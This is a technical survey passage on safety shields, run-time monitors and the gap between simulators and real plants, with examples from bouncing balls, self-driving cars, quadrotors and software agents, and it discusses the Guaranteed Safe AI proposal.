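If simulation results were reliable, a few tests on the plant would be enough. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (Da, Turnau and colleagues, 2025) defines the sim-to-real gap as the difference between a controller's score in the simulator and its score in reality, using the same measure. This gap can be small even when the one-step gap $e(s,a)$ is large.

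Without the shield, the navigation controllers from Corsi and colleagues collided in 1.3% and 2.7% of simulated episodes, but a similar controller collided in 27.8% of episodes on the real wheeled robot. With the shield, there were no collisions in either setting, so the simulator would seem accurate from the shielded results alone. The real test used a smaller area and a controller without a map, so the simulator's inaccuracy may explain only part of the difference in unshielded collisions. For the shielded system, the intervention rate is more informative than the number of collisions. The shield changed at most 1.13% of actions in simulation but acted in 7.8% of steps on the robot.

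Fremont and colleagues compared simulation and test-track results case by case. In their scenario, a self-driving car turns right while a pedestrian crosses the road and hesitates halfway. They simulated 1,294 versions with different starting times, walking distances and pauses, and about 2% were unsafe. They chose two unsafe cases, three safe cases close to unsafe ones, and two clearly safe cases, and ran each several times on the track with a real car and a dummy on a moving platform.

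| Verdict in simulation | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe (2 cases) | 5 runs | 3 runs |
| Safe (5 cases) | 1 run | 14 runs |

Simulation was useful for finding failures. If 2% of cases are unsafe on the track, as in simulation, eight randomly chosen runs would have had a 15% chance of including at least one failure. The eight runs chosen using simulation included five. This matters because track tests take a lot of work. About eight people needed half a day to set up the scenario and another half day to do around 25 runs.

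The simulator was less reliable at showing that a case is safe. One of 15 runs failed, so even if the runs were independent, the true failure rate of such cases could be as high as 28% at 95% confidence. In the run that failed, the car came within 1.94 m of the dummy. The simulated distance for that case was 5.85 m, the second largest of the seven cases, so a large margin in simulation did not mean a large margin on the track. In another case, the distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 m over five runs.

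Some of this variation came from the test equipment, since a person had to start the dummy by hand. To exclude this effect, Fremont and colleagues measured what had happened in four runs and reran the simulations with those conditions. They compared the paths with the Skorokhod metric, which gives the largest deviation in position or time between two paths after allowing for a shift in timing. The simulated and real paths differed by 5 to 11 metres or seconds. Repeated simulations of the same case differed by 1.1 to 3.7, because the driving software did not behave identically each time.

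Like a margin, a bound on this distance can transfer a safety property from the simulator to the real car. If the real car is never more than 5 m from the simulated one, a simulated distance to the pedestrian above 7.5 m guarantees a real distance above 2.5 m, provided the pedestrian's path and the timing match. The largest simulated distance to the pedestrian in the seven cases was 5.95 m, so none of them would meet the 7.5 m threshold. Fremont and colleagues also conclude that their simulator is not yet accurate enough to guarantee anything about the real car.

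They also traced the six unsafe runs to probable causes in the driving software. In four, the car kept switching between yielding and overtaking. In another, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around it. In the run with the collision, it failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. A shield computed from equations of motion would not prevent detection failures, because it needs to know where the pedestrian is.

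### Combining many simulated runs with a few real ones

Real runs are unbiased but scarce. *Prediction-powered inference* is a statistical method that combines them with plentiful simulated runs, which may be biased, and still gives a valid confidence interval for the result on the plant. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) applies it to robots by building a simulated copy of each real test situation with the same robot, objects and background.

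*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses the following version. The experimenter draws $n+N$ test situations at random and chooses $n$ of them, again at random, to run both on the robot and in the simulator. The other $N$ run only in the simulator. If $Y(X)$ is the real result in situation $X$ and $F(X)$ the simulated one, both between 0 and 1, the estimate of the average real result is

$$\hat{A} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} F(X_j) \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(Y(X_i) - F(X_i)\big).$$

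The first term is the simulated average, and the second corrects its bias. Suppose a robot succeeds in 80% of 10,000 simulated situations, and in 100 paired situations its real success rate is 8 percentage points lower than its simulated one. The estimate is then 72%. The method computes an interval for each term, then adds the two lower ends together and the two upper ends together. The resulting interval is valid for any number of runs, however poor the simulator is, as long as the draws are random.

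More simulated runs narrow the interval, but only to a minimum width that depends on how much $Y-F$ varies. For pass-or-fail results without an overall bias, the variance of $Y-F$ equals the share of situations in which simulator and plant disagree. If the real success rate is 70%, the results of real runs alone have a variance of $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$. A simulator that is right in 90% of situations reduces this to 0.10, so 100 paired runs give about the same precision as 210 real runs without a simulator.

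For shields, the method usually offers much less. A shield that passed its simulated tests has no simulated violations, so if $Y$ and $F$ count violations, $F$ is always 0. The estimate then reduces to the average of the real runs:

$$\hat{A} = 0 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Y(X_i).$$

A million clean simulated runs would therefore add nothing to 18 clean real ones. The combined interval would be slightly wider than the interval from the real runs alone, because the method reserves part of the permitted error for the simulated term.

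The simulator is more useful if the experimenter records a graded result, such as the robot's smallest distance to an obstacle in each run, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. This distance varies between runs even when nothing goes wrong, so there is variation for the simulator to predict. But the method then gives an interval for the average distance, and a robot with a large average distance may still collide occasionally.

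The requirement to choose the real tests at random also conflicts with the approach of Fremont and colleagues, who chose cases that looked dangerous in simulation. Their choice was better for finding failures, but the share of unsafe runs on the track does not estimate how often the car would fail in the scenario as a whole. An engineer with 50 days on a test track has to decide how many to use for finding failures and how many for estimating the failure rate, and should keep the two sets of results separate.

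### When regulators accept simulation as evidence

Regulators that accept simulated evidence ask for an assessment of the simulator first. The European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles (Implementing Regulation 2022/1426), for example, require a manufacturer that relies on simulation to show that its tools are credible. The assessment covers what the tools can do, how accurately they reproduce measured data, whether their data and algorithms are sound, what training their users need, and whether they suit the vehicle and its driving conditions.

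For a shield, soundness corresponds to the checks on numerical error, and accuracy to the measured gap between the simulator and the plant. Suitability for the conditions of use requires measurements that cover the states and actions the shield permits. A simulator that passed this assessment for motorway driving would need new evidence before anyone used it to compute a shield for icy roads.

ASME V&V 40, a standard the US Food and Drug Administration uses for simulations of medical devices, requires more evidence when a decision relies more on the simulation and when a wrong decision would have more serious consequences. By this standard, a shield computed from a simulator requires strong evidence, because every entry in its table comes from simulated runs. With an independent emergency stop, less would depend on the table, and an extensive test on the plant would make the approval rely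 less on the simulator.

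## Noticing at run time that the plant has left the model

Tests before deployment cannot cover a ball that wears out months later or a road that freezes overnight. But a controller with a shield measures the state before every decision anyway, so a monitor can check each step of normal operation against the safety game. After the controller takes action $a$ in state $s$, the monitor measures the successor $s'$ and raises an alarm unless the game contains the arrow

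$$[s] \xrightarrow{a} [s'].$$

An offline conformance test makes the same comparison with recorded data. At run time, if the plant started in the winning region, the controller has taken only permitted actions, and every check has passed, then the plant is still in the winning region, by the argument behind Theorem 1. This holds whatever the plant's true equations are, provided the sensors identify the right cell. However, it does not guarantee that the plant will stay in the winning region at the next step.

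### An alarm after one bounce

The ball is released from rest at 7 m. Its real rebound factor is 0.83, but the model assumes a range of 0.85 to 0.97. The shield lets the player wait. After 1.1 s, the ball is at 1.065 m and falling at 10.79 m/s. It bounces just before the next decision at 1.2 s. In the model, a ball from any state in the starting cell would then be rising at between 9.89 and 11.35 m/s. The real ball is rising at 9.67 m/s, eleven cells below the lowest cell that the model allows, so the monitor raises an alarm.

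The ball is still inside the model's winning region at this point. It will climb to 4.82 m, and the limit in the idealised game is 4.30 m. A monitor that only checked whether the ball was in the winning region would not raise an alarm until the bounce after the eighth hit, more than eight seconds later.

Even the early alarm comes too late for this ball if every hit is as weak as the model allows. A hit within 0.3 s of the release would have kept the ball in play, but the monitor has no data on the rebound until the ball bounces. A ball released at 10 m triggers the same alarm, but it climbs to 6.89 m and stays in play if the player hits it every time it rises through 4 m from then on. The player must stop relying on the old table, though, because at 6.89 m the table permits another bounce without a hit, after which the ball reaches only 4.75 m. In the idealised game, the alarm comes in time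 for release heights above 7.32 m.

### Building the monitor, and what it misses

The list of arrows used to compute a shield may not be suitable for monitoring. The ball's list covers only the weakest rebounds and hits, so a monitor using it would raise an alarm at almost every normal bounce. A monitor needs the whole range of successors, for example the lowest and highest value of each variable for each cell and action. For Coshy's grid with 1.43 million cells and two actions, this takes about 11 million numbers, or 23 megabytes at two bytes each. The compact version of the shield for embedded devices leaves these numbers out. If the simulator is fast enough, the monitor can instead run it from the measured state with the extreme parameter values.

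Missing arrows cause false alarms, about twelve in a two-minute run if the sampled game lacks 1% of the model's moves.

The grid also hides small errors. In free flight, the model lowers the ball's velocity by 0.981 m/s per control period. With velocity cells 0.02 m/s wide, a rising ball that loses up to 0.019 m/s more than this still ends in one of the recorded velocity cells. A constant drag of 0.19 m/s² could therefore go unnoticed. This is safe because the shield already allows for the adversary in the game choosing any of those cells.

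A monitor tolerance that the game does not account for is more dangerous. The monitor needs some tolerance because of sensor noise. Suppose it accepts velocity errors of up to 0.05 m/s, but the engineer solved the game without a margin. A ball that loses an extra 0.05 m/s at every decision then never triggers an alarm. With weak hits and a rebound factor of 0.85, the ball still loses energy in every cycle until the player can no longer reach it. The monitor's tolerance should therefore be no larger than the margin in the game.

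A running average of the signed errors can reveal such a bias. If each comparison has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s, a bias of 0.05 m/s stands out after 100 decisions, or ten seconds.

### ModelPlex: deriving the monitor from a proof

If the model consists of equations and someone has proved it safe, a theorem prover can derive the run-time check automatically, using the method in *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016). The paper's example is a tank with a maximum level $m$. At each decision, the controller may choose any net inflow $f$ between $-1$ and $(m-x)/T$ litres a second, where $x$ is the current level and $T$ is the maximum number of seconds until the next decision. The level then cannot exceed $m$, even if the inflow continues for the full $T$ seconds.

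The derivation starts from the statement that some run of the model leads from the previous measured state to the current one. A computer cannot easily check this statement while the machine is running, because it refers to loops and differential equations. The prover therefore replaces the loop with a single pass and the differential equation with its solution. It proves in advance whatever is always true, and the remaining conditions become the monitor. With a plus sign for the newly measured values, they are

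$$-1 \le f^+ \le \frac{m-x}{T}, \quad x^+ = x + f^+ t^+, \quad x \ge 0, \quad x^+ \ge 0, \quad 0 \le t^+ \le T.$$

The program only has to insert measured numbers into the formula. If the starting state meets the proof's assumptions and every check passes, then each measured state is safe by Theorem 1 of Mitsch and Platzer. A black-box simulator has no equations to derive a formula from, so the arrows of a safety game serve as the check instead.

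This check, the *model monitor*, can also detect the problem too late. Suppose the tank holds 100 litres and contains 98, and $T$ is four seconds. The controller may choose an inflow of 0.5 litres a second. If the valve actually lets in 0.6, the level after four seconds would be 100.4 litres, so the tank is already overflowing when the alarm sounds.

Mitsch and Platzer therefore add two monitors that act before the command reaches the valve. The *controller monitor* checks that the proof permits the chosen action, as a shield does. The *prediction monitor* checks that the next state will be safe even if the plant deviates from the model by up to a stated bound. With a possible deviation of 0.1 litres a second, it rejects an inflow of 0.5 and accepts at most 0.4. The tank then stays within its limit during the step in which the model monitor first detects the deviation, and a fallback can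 take over.

The equation for $x^+$ also requires the measured level to match the prediction exactly, and no real sensor is that accurate. Mitsch and Platzer acknowledge that monitors for exact models would trigger the fallback fairly often, and recommend including the expected sensor errors and disturbances in the model before proving it safe. They treat frequent alarms as a sign that the model needs revision.

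*VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) extends the chain of proofs to the program that runs on the machine, and the result was tested on commodity robot hardware. The remaining assumption is that the physical environment behaves as modelled, which verified monitors check at run time. No proof can remove this assumption. As Platzer puts it in *Verified Models & Verified Runtime Validation*, there is no source code for physics, so a monitor can only compare what it observes with the model.

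### Keeping several candidate models

An alarm shows that the model is wrong but doesn't provide a better one. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, prepare alternatives in advance. Their program starts with a set of candidate models, each with its own safety proof and monitors, and repeats three steps:

1. It finds the actions that every remaining model considers safe.
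2. The learner picks one of these actions and observes the result.
3. The program discards every model whose monitor rules out that result.

In the bouncing-ball game, a hit might act at once in one candidate model and one control period late in another. With a rebound factor of 0.85, the player must keep the peaks above 4.30 m in the first model and above 4.86 m in the second. The player starts with the higher limit. The first hit shows which candidate is wrong, and if the hit acted at once, the player can use the lower limit from then on. A second version of the algorithm gives priority to safe actions that tell the candidates apart.

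The safety theorem requires an accurate model among the initial candidates. This model never contradicts an observation, so the program never discards it, and every action the learner takes is safe according to it. The theorem also requires that there is always an action that all remaining models permit. Adding candidates makes it easier to include an accurate model but harder to find an action they all permit. For example, a third candidate in which hits act two periods late would leave the player with no safe action from any height.

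Fulton and Platzer tested the method on a simulated cruise control whose acceleration was multiplied by an unknown factor. Over 1,000 training episodes, the method had no safety violations and avoided 204 crashes that occurred with an earlier method. The candidate models included the true one by design, so the experiment illustrates the theorem but does not show how to find a sufficient set of candidates for a real car.

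The printed algorithm also behaves badly if this assumption fails. It permits an action when all remaining models permit it. Once observations have refuted every candidate, this condition holds trivially for every action, so the program would permit everything despite having no model that fits the plant. An implementation should treat an empty set of models as an alarm.

A change in the plant during operation can also rule out every candidate model. Suppose the candidates are a ball with a factor of 0.87 and one with 0.83. Observations of a warm ball at 0.87 rule out the second candidate, and once the ball cools to 0.83, further observations rule out the first as well. Fulton and Platzer restore the full set of models when a car moves from one subtask to the next, such as from an intersection to a crosswalk. If the plant can change at any moment, one of the candidates would have to model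 the change itself.

### Shrinking the trusted region

An engineer can assume one model plus an unknown disturbance within a bound, rather than list separate models. The bound can then be tested during operation. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac et al., 2017) does this with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, the method behind the car filter discussed earlier. The method gives each state a value. States with a value of at least zero form the trusted region, where the system can stay safe despite the worst disturbance within the bound. Higher thresholds give smaller regions inside it.

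These smaller regions are useful because the plant cannot leave a region without crossing its edge, so the disturbance bound only has to hold at the edge to keep the plant inside. If flight data cast doubt on the bound near the edge of the large region, the system can retreat to a smaller one whose edge lies where the bound still holds.

The framework of Fisac and colleagues works with any learning algorithm. Its safety controller overrides the learner when the learner reaches the edge of the trusted region or when new observations reduce confidence in the disturbance bound. In their experiment, a quadrotor learned to fly by reinforcement learning without crashing, although the safety analysis treated it as a simple point mass. When the experimenters introduced a strong disturbance during flight, the quadrotor retreated from it. An earlier paper, *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian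 Processes*, checked a learned model online and tested the approach on a simulated cart-pole and a quadrotor.

The retreat is safe only if the bound holds at the edge of some smaller region that the vehicle can still reach. A sudden gust may push the vehicle past every such edge before the test has enough data to reject the bound. The experiment shows that the quadrotor could retreat from one disturbance, but not how strong or sudden a disturbance can be before the method fails.

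In *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics*, Shih, Meier and Rai start with a conservative safe set and update it as data about the dynamics come in. This is safer than starting with a large set and waiting for an alarm, provided the initial set is small enough to be safe on the real plant.

For a grid shield, an engineer could compute several tables in advance, for example for minimum rebound factors of 0.85, 0.84 and 0.83. After a rebound factor of 0.83, the controller would switch to the most cautious table. In the idealised game, this works for the ball at 6.89 m, which is above that table's limit of 5.04 m, but not for the ball at 4.82 m. Starting with the cautious table and switching to a more permissive one would have worked for both balls, but that switch requires evidence that weak rebounds do not occur, and a hundred strong rebounds of a warm ball are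 not enough evidence.

### Learning the model during operation

*Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that starts without a model. While the learner acts, the program records each sequence of actions and outcomes, builds a finite model that reproduces these records, and computes a shield from it. It updates the model and the shield regularly during training.

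To predict dangers the learner has not yet met, the program merges states that appear to behave alike. If driving forward next to a wall caused a crash in one place, the shield may also forbid it in a similar place. The standard learning algorithm merges two states unless the data show that they differ, which leads to many wrong merges early on. Waga and colleagues merge two states only if they share a long enough sequence of actions and outcomes.

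The program treats an untried action as safe, because otherwise the shield would block almost everything at the start and the learner could not explore. The shield therefore gives no safety guarantee early on. The learner may take a dangerous action, and may take it again in similar places until the program identifies those places as similar. Theorem 13 guarantees safety only once the learned model reproduces every behaviour of the real system. Waga and colleagues argue that the shield eventually becomes safe if the learner explores all the actions the shield permits, but these include dangerous actions that the shield does not yet block.

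The method reduced accidents in the experiments, but not enough for most real machines. In a task with two robots on a small grid, the average number of training episodes with undesired behaviour fell from 6,996 to 5,623. In a car-racing simulation, the number of episodes in which the car spun out fell by about 77%, from 180 to roughly 41. The method assumes that the actions of the controller and the environment together determine the outcome, so Waga and colleagues removed other randomness from the tasks.

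Observations from the plant can also improve a shield computed from a simulator. Whenever the monitor detects a successor that the game lacks, the program can add the missing arrow and solve the game again. Adding an arrow can only remove permissions, so a correct new arrow never makes the shield less safe. However, each arrow corrects only one cell, and a wrong rebound factor affects every cell from which the ball can reach the ground. Widening the factor's range after the first weak bounce corrects all of these cells.

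### What to do after an alarm

Outside the winning region, the shield's table permits no action, but the controller still has to do something. Könighofer and colleagues mention that it could take a predefined action, such as braking or landing, or be allowed only the safest action available. An alarm inside the winning region raises the same problem, because the table still permits actions there but was computed from a model that is wrong.

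The game itself can provide a ranking of the actions. The loop that computes the winning region removes losing cells in several passes. Let $n(C)$ be the pass in which it removes cell $C$, with $n(C)=0$ for unsafe cells and $n(C)=\infty$ for cells it never removes. From a cell removed in pass $n$, the controller can stay safe for at least $n-1$ more decisions against any adversary. The least dangerous action is then the one with the best worst case:

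$$a^* \in \arg\max_a \ \min_{C \xrightarrow{a} C'} n(C').$$

Ranking actions by how long they delay a violation in the worst case requires storing one extra number per cell. It may still lead to a poor choice, because the worst case rarely happens. A ball with a peak of 4.1 m is outside the winning region, but a hit of average strength and a rebound factor of 0.91, the middle of the modelled range, bring it back to 4.5 m. Outside the winning region, it may therefore be better to choose the action with the lowest probability of a violation. Both rankings come from the model, so they are useful if the game missed an arrow, but much less useful if an alarm has just shown that the equations are wrong.

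A fixed fallback doesn't need the table, but it still depends on a model. For a car, the natural fallback is braking, which from 20 m/s takes about 22 m with a friction coefficient of 0.92 but 51 m with 0.4. If the monitor raises an alarm because the car has begun to slide, the same loss of grip makes the planned braking distance too short.

Shutting down is not always safe either. A quadrotor falls if it switches off its motors. If the HYDAC pump stops while the machine is still drawing oil, the oil level in the tank can drop below its lower limit before the pump's compulsory wait ends and it can restart.

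No monitor can solve this problem without some assumption about the plant. Mitsch and Platzer guarantee that their fallback is safe only if the plant's deviation from the model is bounded, since the plant could otherwise behave in any way. Without such a bound, the monitor still detects deviations at the measured points, but Mitsch and Platzer describe the fallback only as "best-effort mitigation".

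But the fallback's model can be much simpler than the shield's. For braking in a straight line, it may need only a lower bound on deceleration and an upper bound on the delay. If tests on the worst permitted road surface show that the car always brakes at 3 m/s² or more, it can stop from 20 m/s within 67 m, plus 20 m for each second of delay. The shield must keep that distance ahead of the car clear at all times, because the controller cannot clear it after the alarm.

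## What can be claimed for guarantees from world models

A *world model* is any model, written by hand or learned, that predicts the results of an action. The equations of the bouncing ball are a world model, and so is a neural network that predicts the next camera image. In their review of shielding, Könighofer and colleagues write that a shield's guarantees are "always relative to the world model". This holds for both handwritten and learned models.

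A shield can ensure that a car's controller never enters a state marked as a collision, but it cannot ensure that the vision system classifies objects correctly. If the vision system mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow, the shield looks up the state "road clear", finds that driving on is safe there, and permits it. The proof that driving on is safe in that state is correct, but the car is in a different state.

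### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to build guarantees of this kind for AI systems in general. Their design has three components:

- The *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world.
- The *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

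A grid shield has the same structure. Its transition function is the world model, the safe set $\varphi$ is the specification, and the loop that solves the safety game serves as the verifier. The proposal is much broader, and its examples include self-driving cars, household robots and medical diagnosis.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked. A trained black-box simulator is at level 1, just above having no model. A model fully audited by human experts is at level 3, and one formally verified as a sound abstraction of physical laws is at level 4. They expect models engineers write by hand to reach level 4 or higher, which seems generous by their own definitions. Experts can audit the bouncing ball's equations in a few minutes, but the model is a sound abstraction of a real ball only if the assumed range of rebound factors contains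 the real one.

The proposal deals with errors in the world model in several ways, most of which have a counterpart in shielding. The model should cover every effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, allow for more than can really happen, as a margin does. Nobody can predict people accurately, so the model can give a set of possible behaviours for them, and the verifier must check the specification for each one. The driving shield of Cano Córdoba and colleagues treats pedestrians this way. Run-time monitors check whether the model's assumptions still hold, and if they do not, a backup system with weaker assumptions takes over.

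The proposal also expresses doubt about the model as a probability. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most $\epsilon$ at each step, and a controller is provably safe in the model for $n$ steps, then Dalrymple and colleagues put the probability that it is safe in the real world at

$$(1-\epsilon)^n$$

or more. This matches the earlier calculation for a margin that sometimes fails, in the version for independent failures. If the errors may be related, the safe figure is the lower one, $1-n\epsilon$. In either case someone still has to find $\epsilon$, and for a physical machine that takes measurements.

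### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Critics doubt that such models are possible for the dangers that matter most. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds discusses a proposal that would require a model of human biology. He compares this to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since researchers do not yet know what much of human RNA does. Dalrymple and colleagues partly agree, noting that even a perfect model of physics would not show whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells that physics alone cannot supply.

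Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, answers critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She argues that a model has to be accurate but not exact. For example, a proof can rely on the claim that a temperature will stay below 50, which can be true even if the exact temperature isn't predicted. In a separate discussion, Martinez Suñe adds that the specification may allow some probability of harm, so the approach does not require a failure rate of zero.

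This reply is correct, but a sound model can still be useless. A model that only bounds the temperature below a million degrees is sound, but no practical safety proof follows from it. In the comments on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that sound models with useful content are feasible. The ball example provides evidence for both sides. The uniform margin for a weak rebound left no winning region, while widening the range of the rebound factor left one, at least for a player with perfect timing. The difference comes from knowing where the error arises. Engineers often know this about a machine, but no comparable knowledge exists for human psychology, and another commenter asked how anyone would construct a sound model of it.

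One way to answer an objection is to choose a narrower problem. Steve Omohundro, also a co-author, responds to the objection about DNA by describing a synthesis machine that makes only sequences from an approved list, which a biosafety board might draw up. The proof then has to cover the machine and possible attacks on it, but not the human body, which makes the problem much easier to solve. But the machine refuses harmless sequences that are not on the list, and the proof offers no protection if the board approves a harmful one.

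Hatfield-Dodds accepts that the approach suits well-understood, closed domains. He objects that its advocates cite such domains to argue that it is feasible, but cite powerful general AI to argue that it is necessary. This is a fair criticism of the wider programme, but it doesn't apply to a shield for an oil pump, whose domain is closed. He also argues that run-time monitoring would be pointless if there were a guarantee. That would be true of an unconditional guarantee, but a shield's guarantee has a condition, and the monitor checks whether the plant still meets it.

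Dalrymple and colleagues also respond to the claim that the world is too complex by arguing that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be a serious danger, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument is less convincing, because a harmful plan has to work in one situation, whereas a safety proof needs a model that covers every situation the system may meet. The system's predictive ability may also lie in a network that nobody can audit, which would put it at level 1 of their scale.

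A more defensible claim is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes those assumptions explicit. If a model states that the rebound factor is at least 0.85, for example, an engineer can check this assumption by measuring the factor.

Hatfield-Dodds calls the agenda "vaporware". In early 2025, a commenter defending the agenda agreed that there were no compelling demonstrations yet and pointed to projects funded by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) as future tests. Dalrymple was at ARIA when the proposal appeared. Ammann mentions passenger aviation, railways and autonomous vehicles as current or near-term applications. The models in all three fields draw on long engineering traditions.

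### Shields inside a learned world model

When nobody can write down the equations, a program can learn the world model from data. Goodall and Belardinelli (2024), in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, compute a shield in such a model while the controller runs. They use DreamerV3, a learning system that compresses camera images and past actions into a list of numbers called the *latent state* and learns to predict how it changes. Before each action, the shield does the following:

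1. It starts from the current latent state and simulates $m$ possible futures of $n$ steps each, with the learner choosing the actions.
2. A second learned component, the cost predictor, estimates which of these futures contain a violation.
3. If the share of safe futures is high enough, the learner's action goes ahead. Otherwise, a learned backup controller acts.

Their Theorem 2 states when the estimated probability of staying safe is within $\epsilon$ of the true one. Let $T(\cdot \mid s)$ be the true distribution of the next state under the learner's control, and $\hat{T}(\cdot \mid s)$ the learned one. The theorem requires that

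$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(T(\cdot \mid s)\,\big\|\,\hat{T}(\cdot \mid s)\big) \le \frac{\epsilon^2}{2n^2} \quad \text{for every state } s,$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, measures how far the learned distribution is from the true one. By a standard inequality, the two distributions then differ by at most $\epsilon/2n$ in the probability they give to any event in the next step. Over $n$ steps, this adds up to at most $\epsilon/2$. If the shield simulates at least $(2/\epsilon^2)\ln(2/\delta)$ futures, sampling contributes no more than another $\epsilon/2$, with probability $1-\delta$.

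The condition is very demanding. Suppose the shield looks 20 steps ahead and should estimate the risk to within five percentage points. If both distributions are normal with the same standard deviation $\sigma$, their averages may differ by at most $\epsilon\sigma/n$, or 0.0025 standard deviations. For a ball whose speed after a bounce varies with a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s, the learned average would have to be within half a millimetre per second of the true one. Estimating it that precisely would take about 160,000 bounces at a single impact speed. Simulating enough futures is easy by comparison, since about 2,950 per decision are enough for 95% confidence.

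If the real system can do something that the learned model considers impossible, the divergence is infinite and the theorem does not apply. This corresponds to a missing arrow in a safety game. Goodall and Belardinelli call the assumption "quite strong" and say it may hold only once the learner has sufficiently explored the whole state space. They add that it may only need to hold in the states that matter for safety, but those include the states near a violation, which a cautious learner rarely visits.

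They tested the method in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot must reach goals while avoiding hazards. The table compares one version of their shield with a DreamerV3 controller that had no shield but received an adaptive penalty for violations.

| Task | Violations in training, shield | Violations in training, penalty only | Final score, shield | Final score, penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
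| PointGoal1, 1 million frames | 9,354 | 24,996 | 17.3 | 19.2 |
| PointGoal2, 1.5 million frames | 29,720 | 52,157 | 10.6 | 15.8 |
| CarGoal1, 1 million frames | 11,423 | 28,639 | 8.9 | 11.2 |

The shield reduced violations by 43% to 63%, though thousands remained, and scores were 10% to 33% lower. The counts cover all of training, including the early phase when the model had seen little data and the backup controller had barely learned to avoid hazards. They therefore show that a learned shield can make training less dangerous, but they don't measure how safe the finished controller is. Since Safety Gym is a simulator, they also provide no evidence about a real robot.

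Even a perfect estimate would limit the risk only for the next $n$ steps, so the threshold in the shield's settings is not the failure rate of the shielded system. If the shield accepts a 10% risk in each stretch of 20 steps, and these risks are independent, the probability of at least one violation over 1,000 steps is 99.5%. Könighofer and colleagues describe a related problem with shields that permit an action whenever a safe enough continuation exists. In their example, the controller can take a risky action at each of four steps, with a 10% probability of a violation each time, and the total risk is supposed to stay at or below 10%. The shield permits the risky action every time because the controller could still behave safely afterwards, so a controller that always takes it has a total risk of 34%.

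### What learning adds to the problem

A learned model rules out some of the checks that a conventional simulator allows. With equations, an engineer can separate numerical error from model error and estimate the numerical error by halving the time step. A neural network that predicts the next state directly has no equations to compare with its output, so its prediction error can't be separated in this way and can be measured only on new data. The network also has no rebound factor that the engineer could widen if they suspect that some balls are less elastic than those in the data.

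The error also tends to be largest where the data are thin. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that many machine-learning methods are prone to being "confidently incorrect in novel situations". Training reduces the average error over the recorded data, but a shield requires a bound on the error in every state it permits. Suppose a network predicts the ball's velocity to within 0.01 m/s in 99% of the recorded states and is wrong by 1 m/s in the 1% near the edge of the winning region. Its average error is only about 0.02 m/s, the width of one of Coshy's velocity cells, but a shield computed from it could fail near that edge, where the shield is most needed. A shield that works well makes this worse over time, because it keeps the system away from the states where more data are needed.

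*Latent safety filters* apply the Hamilton-Jacobi method, which the car filter of Sahin and colleagues also uses, to the latent states of a learned world model. They can therefore filter for failures that are hard to describe in coordinates, such as spilling the contents of a bag. But the filter computes the value of a latent state from futures that the world model predicts. If the training data contain no spills from a certain position, the model may predict no spill there, and the filter will classify the position as safe.

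A common precaution is to train several networks on the same data and treat states in which their predictions disagree as unsafe. This catches many unfamiliar situations, but the networks can agree and all be wrong. If every ball in the data was warm, five networks may all predict a rebound factor of 0.87 for a cold ball whose actual factor is 0.83. The cold ball looks the same as a warm one in the camera image, so nothing in the input shows that it is unfamiliar.

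The one-step argument for margins could in principle work for latent states too. An engineer would convert the next camera image into a latent state and compare it with the predicted one. If the difference stayed within a bound that the shield allowed for, the latent state would remain in the winning region. However, this would show only that the system stays in latent states that the learned cost predictor classifies as safe. The predictor can misclassify a state, just as the vision system can misclassify an object, so the robot could hit someone while its latent state is classified as safe. A claim that the real robot is safe therefore needs separate evidence about the predictor's mistakes, especially about dangerous states that it classifies as safe.

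### Software environments

AI agents that operate software also move from a clean test environment to a messier real one. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, propose treating this as the same problem roboticists have with simulators. They divide the gap into differences in what the agent observes, which actions it can take, what those actions lead to, and what counts as success. Among other remedies, they suggest shields that check an agent's tool calls before they run.

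Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, measured the gap for 21 language models. They tested the models on 199 tasks in which an agent has to call the right tool, disturbed in 22 ways that were each based on a documented fault or a published study. Typing errors and paraphrases lowered accuracy by less than 5%. Errors after the first call, such as timeouts, lowered it by about 30%, and misleading information about the tools lowered it by about 40%. Larger models were not reliably more robust.

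These results depend on which disturbances the researchers chose, because a benchmark, like a parameter sweep for a physical simulator, can measure only the differences that somebody has thought of. Rewording a request did little harm, but changing its language can do much more. In figures reproduced by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5% with English requests to 28.5% with Chinese ones, and Qwen3-Next-80B's rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. The models often understood the request and chose the right tool, but filled in values in Chinese where the tool expected English.

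Training on disturbed examples helps somewhat. A small model that Zhou and colleagues trained this way closed about 27% of the gap for errors after a call, although its training included no such errors. But such training improves the agent's average performance, while a shield must cover everything that can follow a call.

The safety game works well for software, where states are often discrete and so need no grid or rounding to the nearest cell. The margin, however, has to be a list of additional outcomes rather than a distance, because the difference between a timeout and a successful reply can't be measured as a small error.

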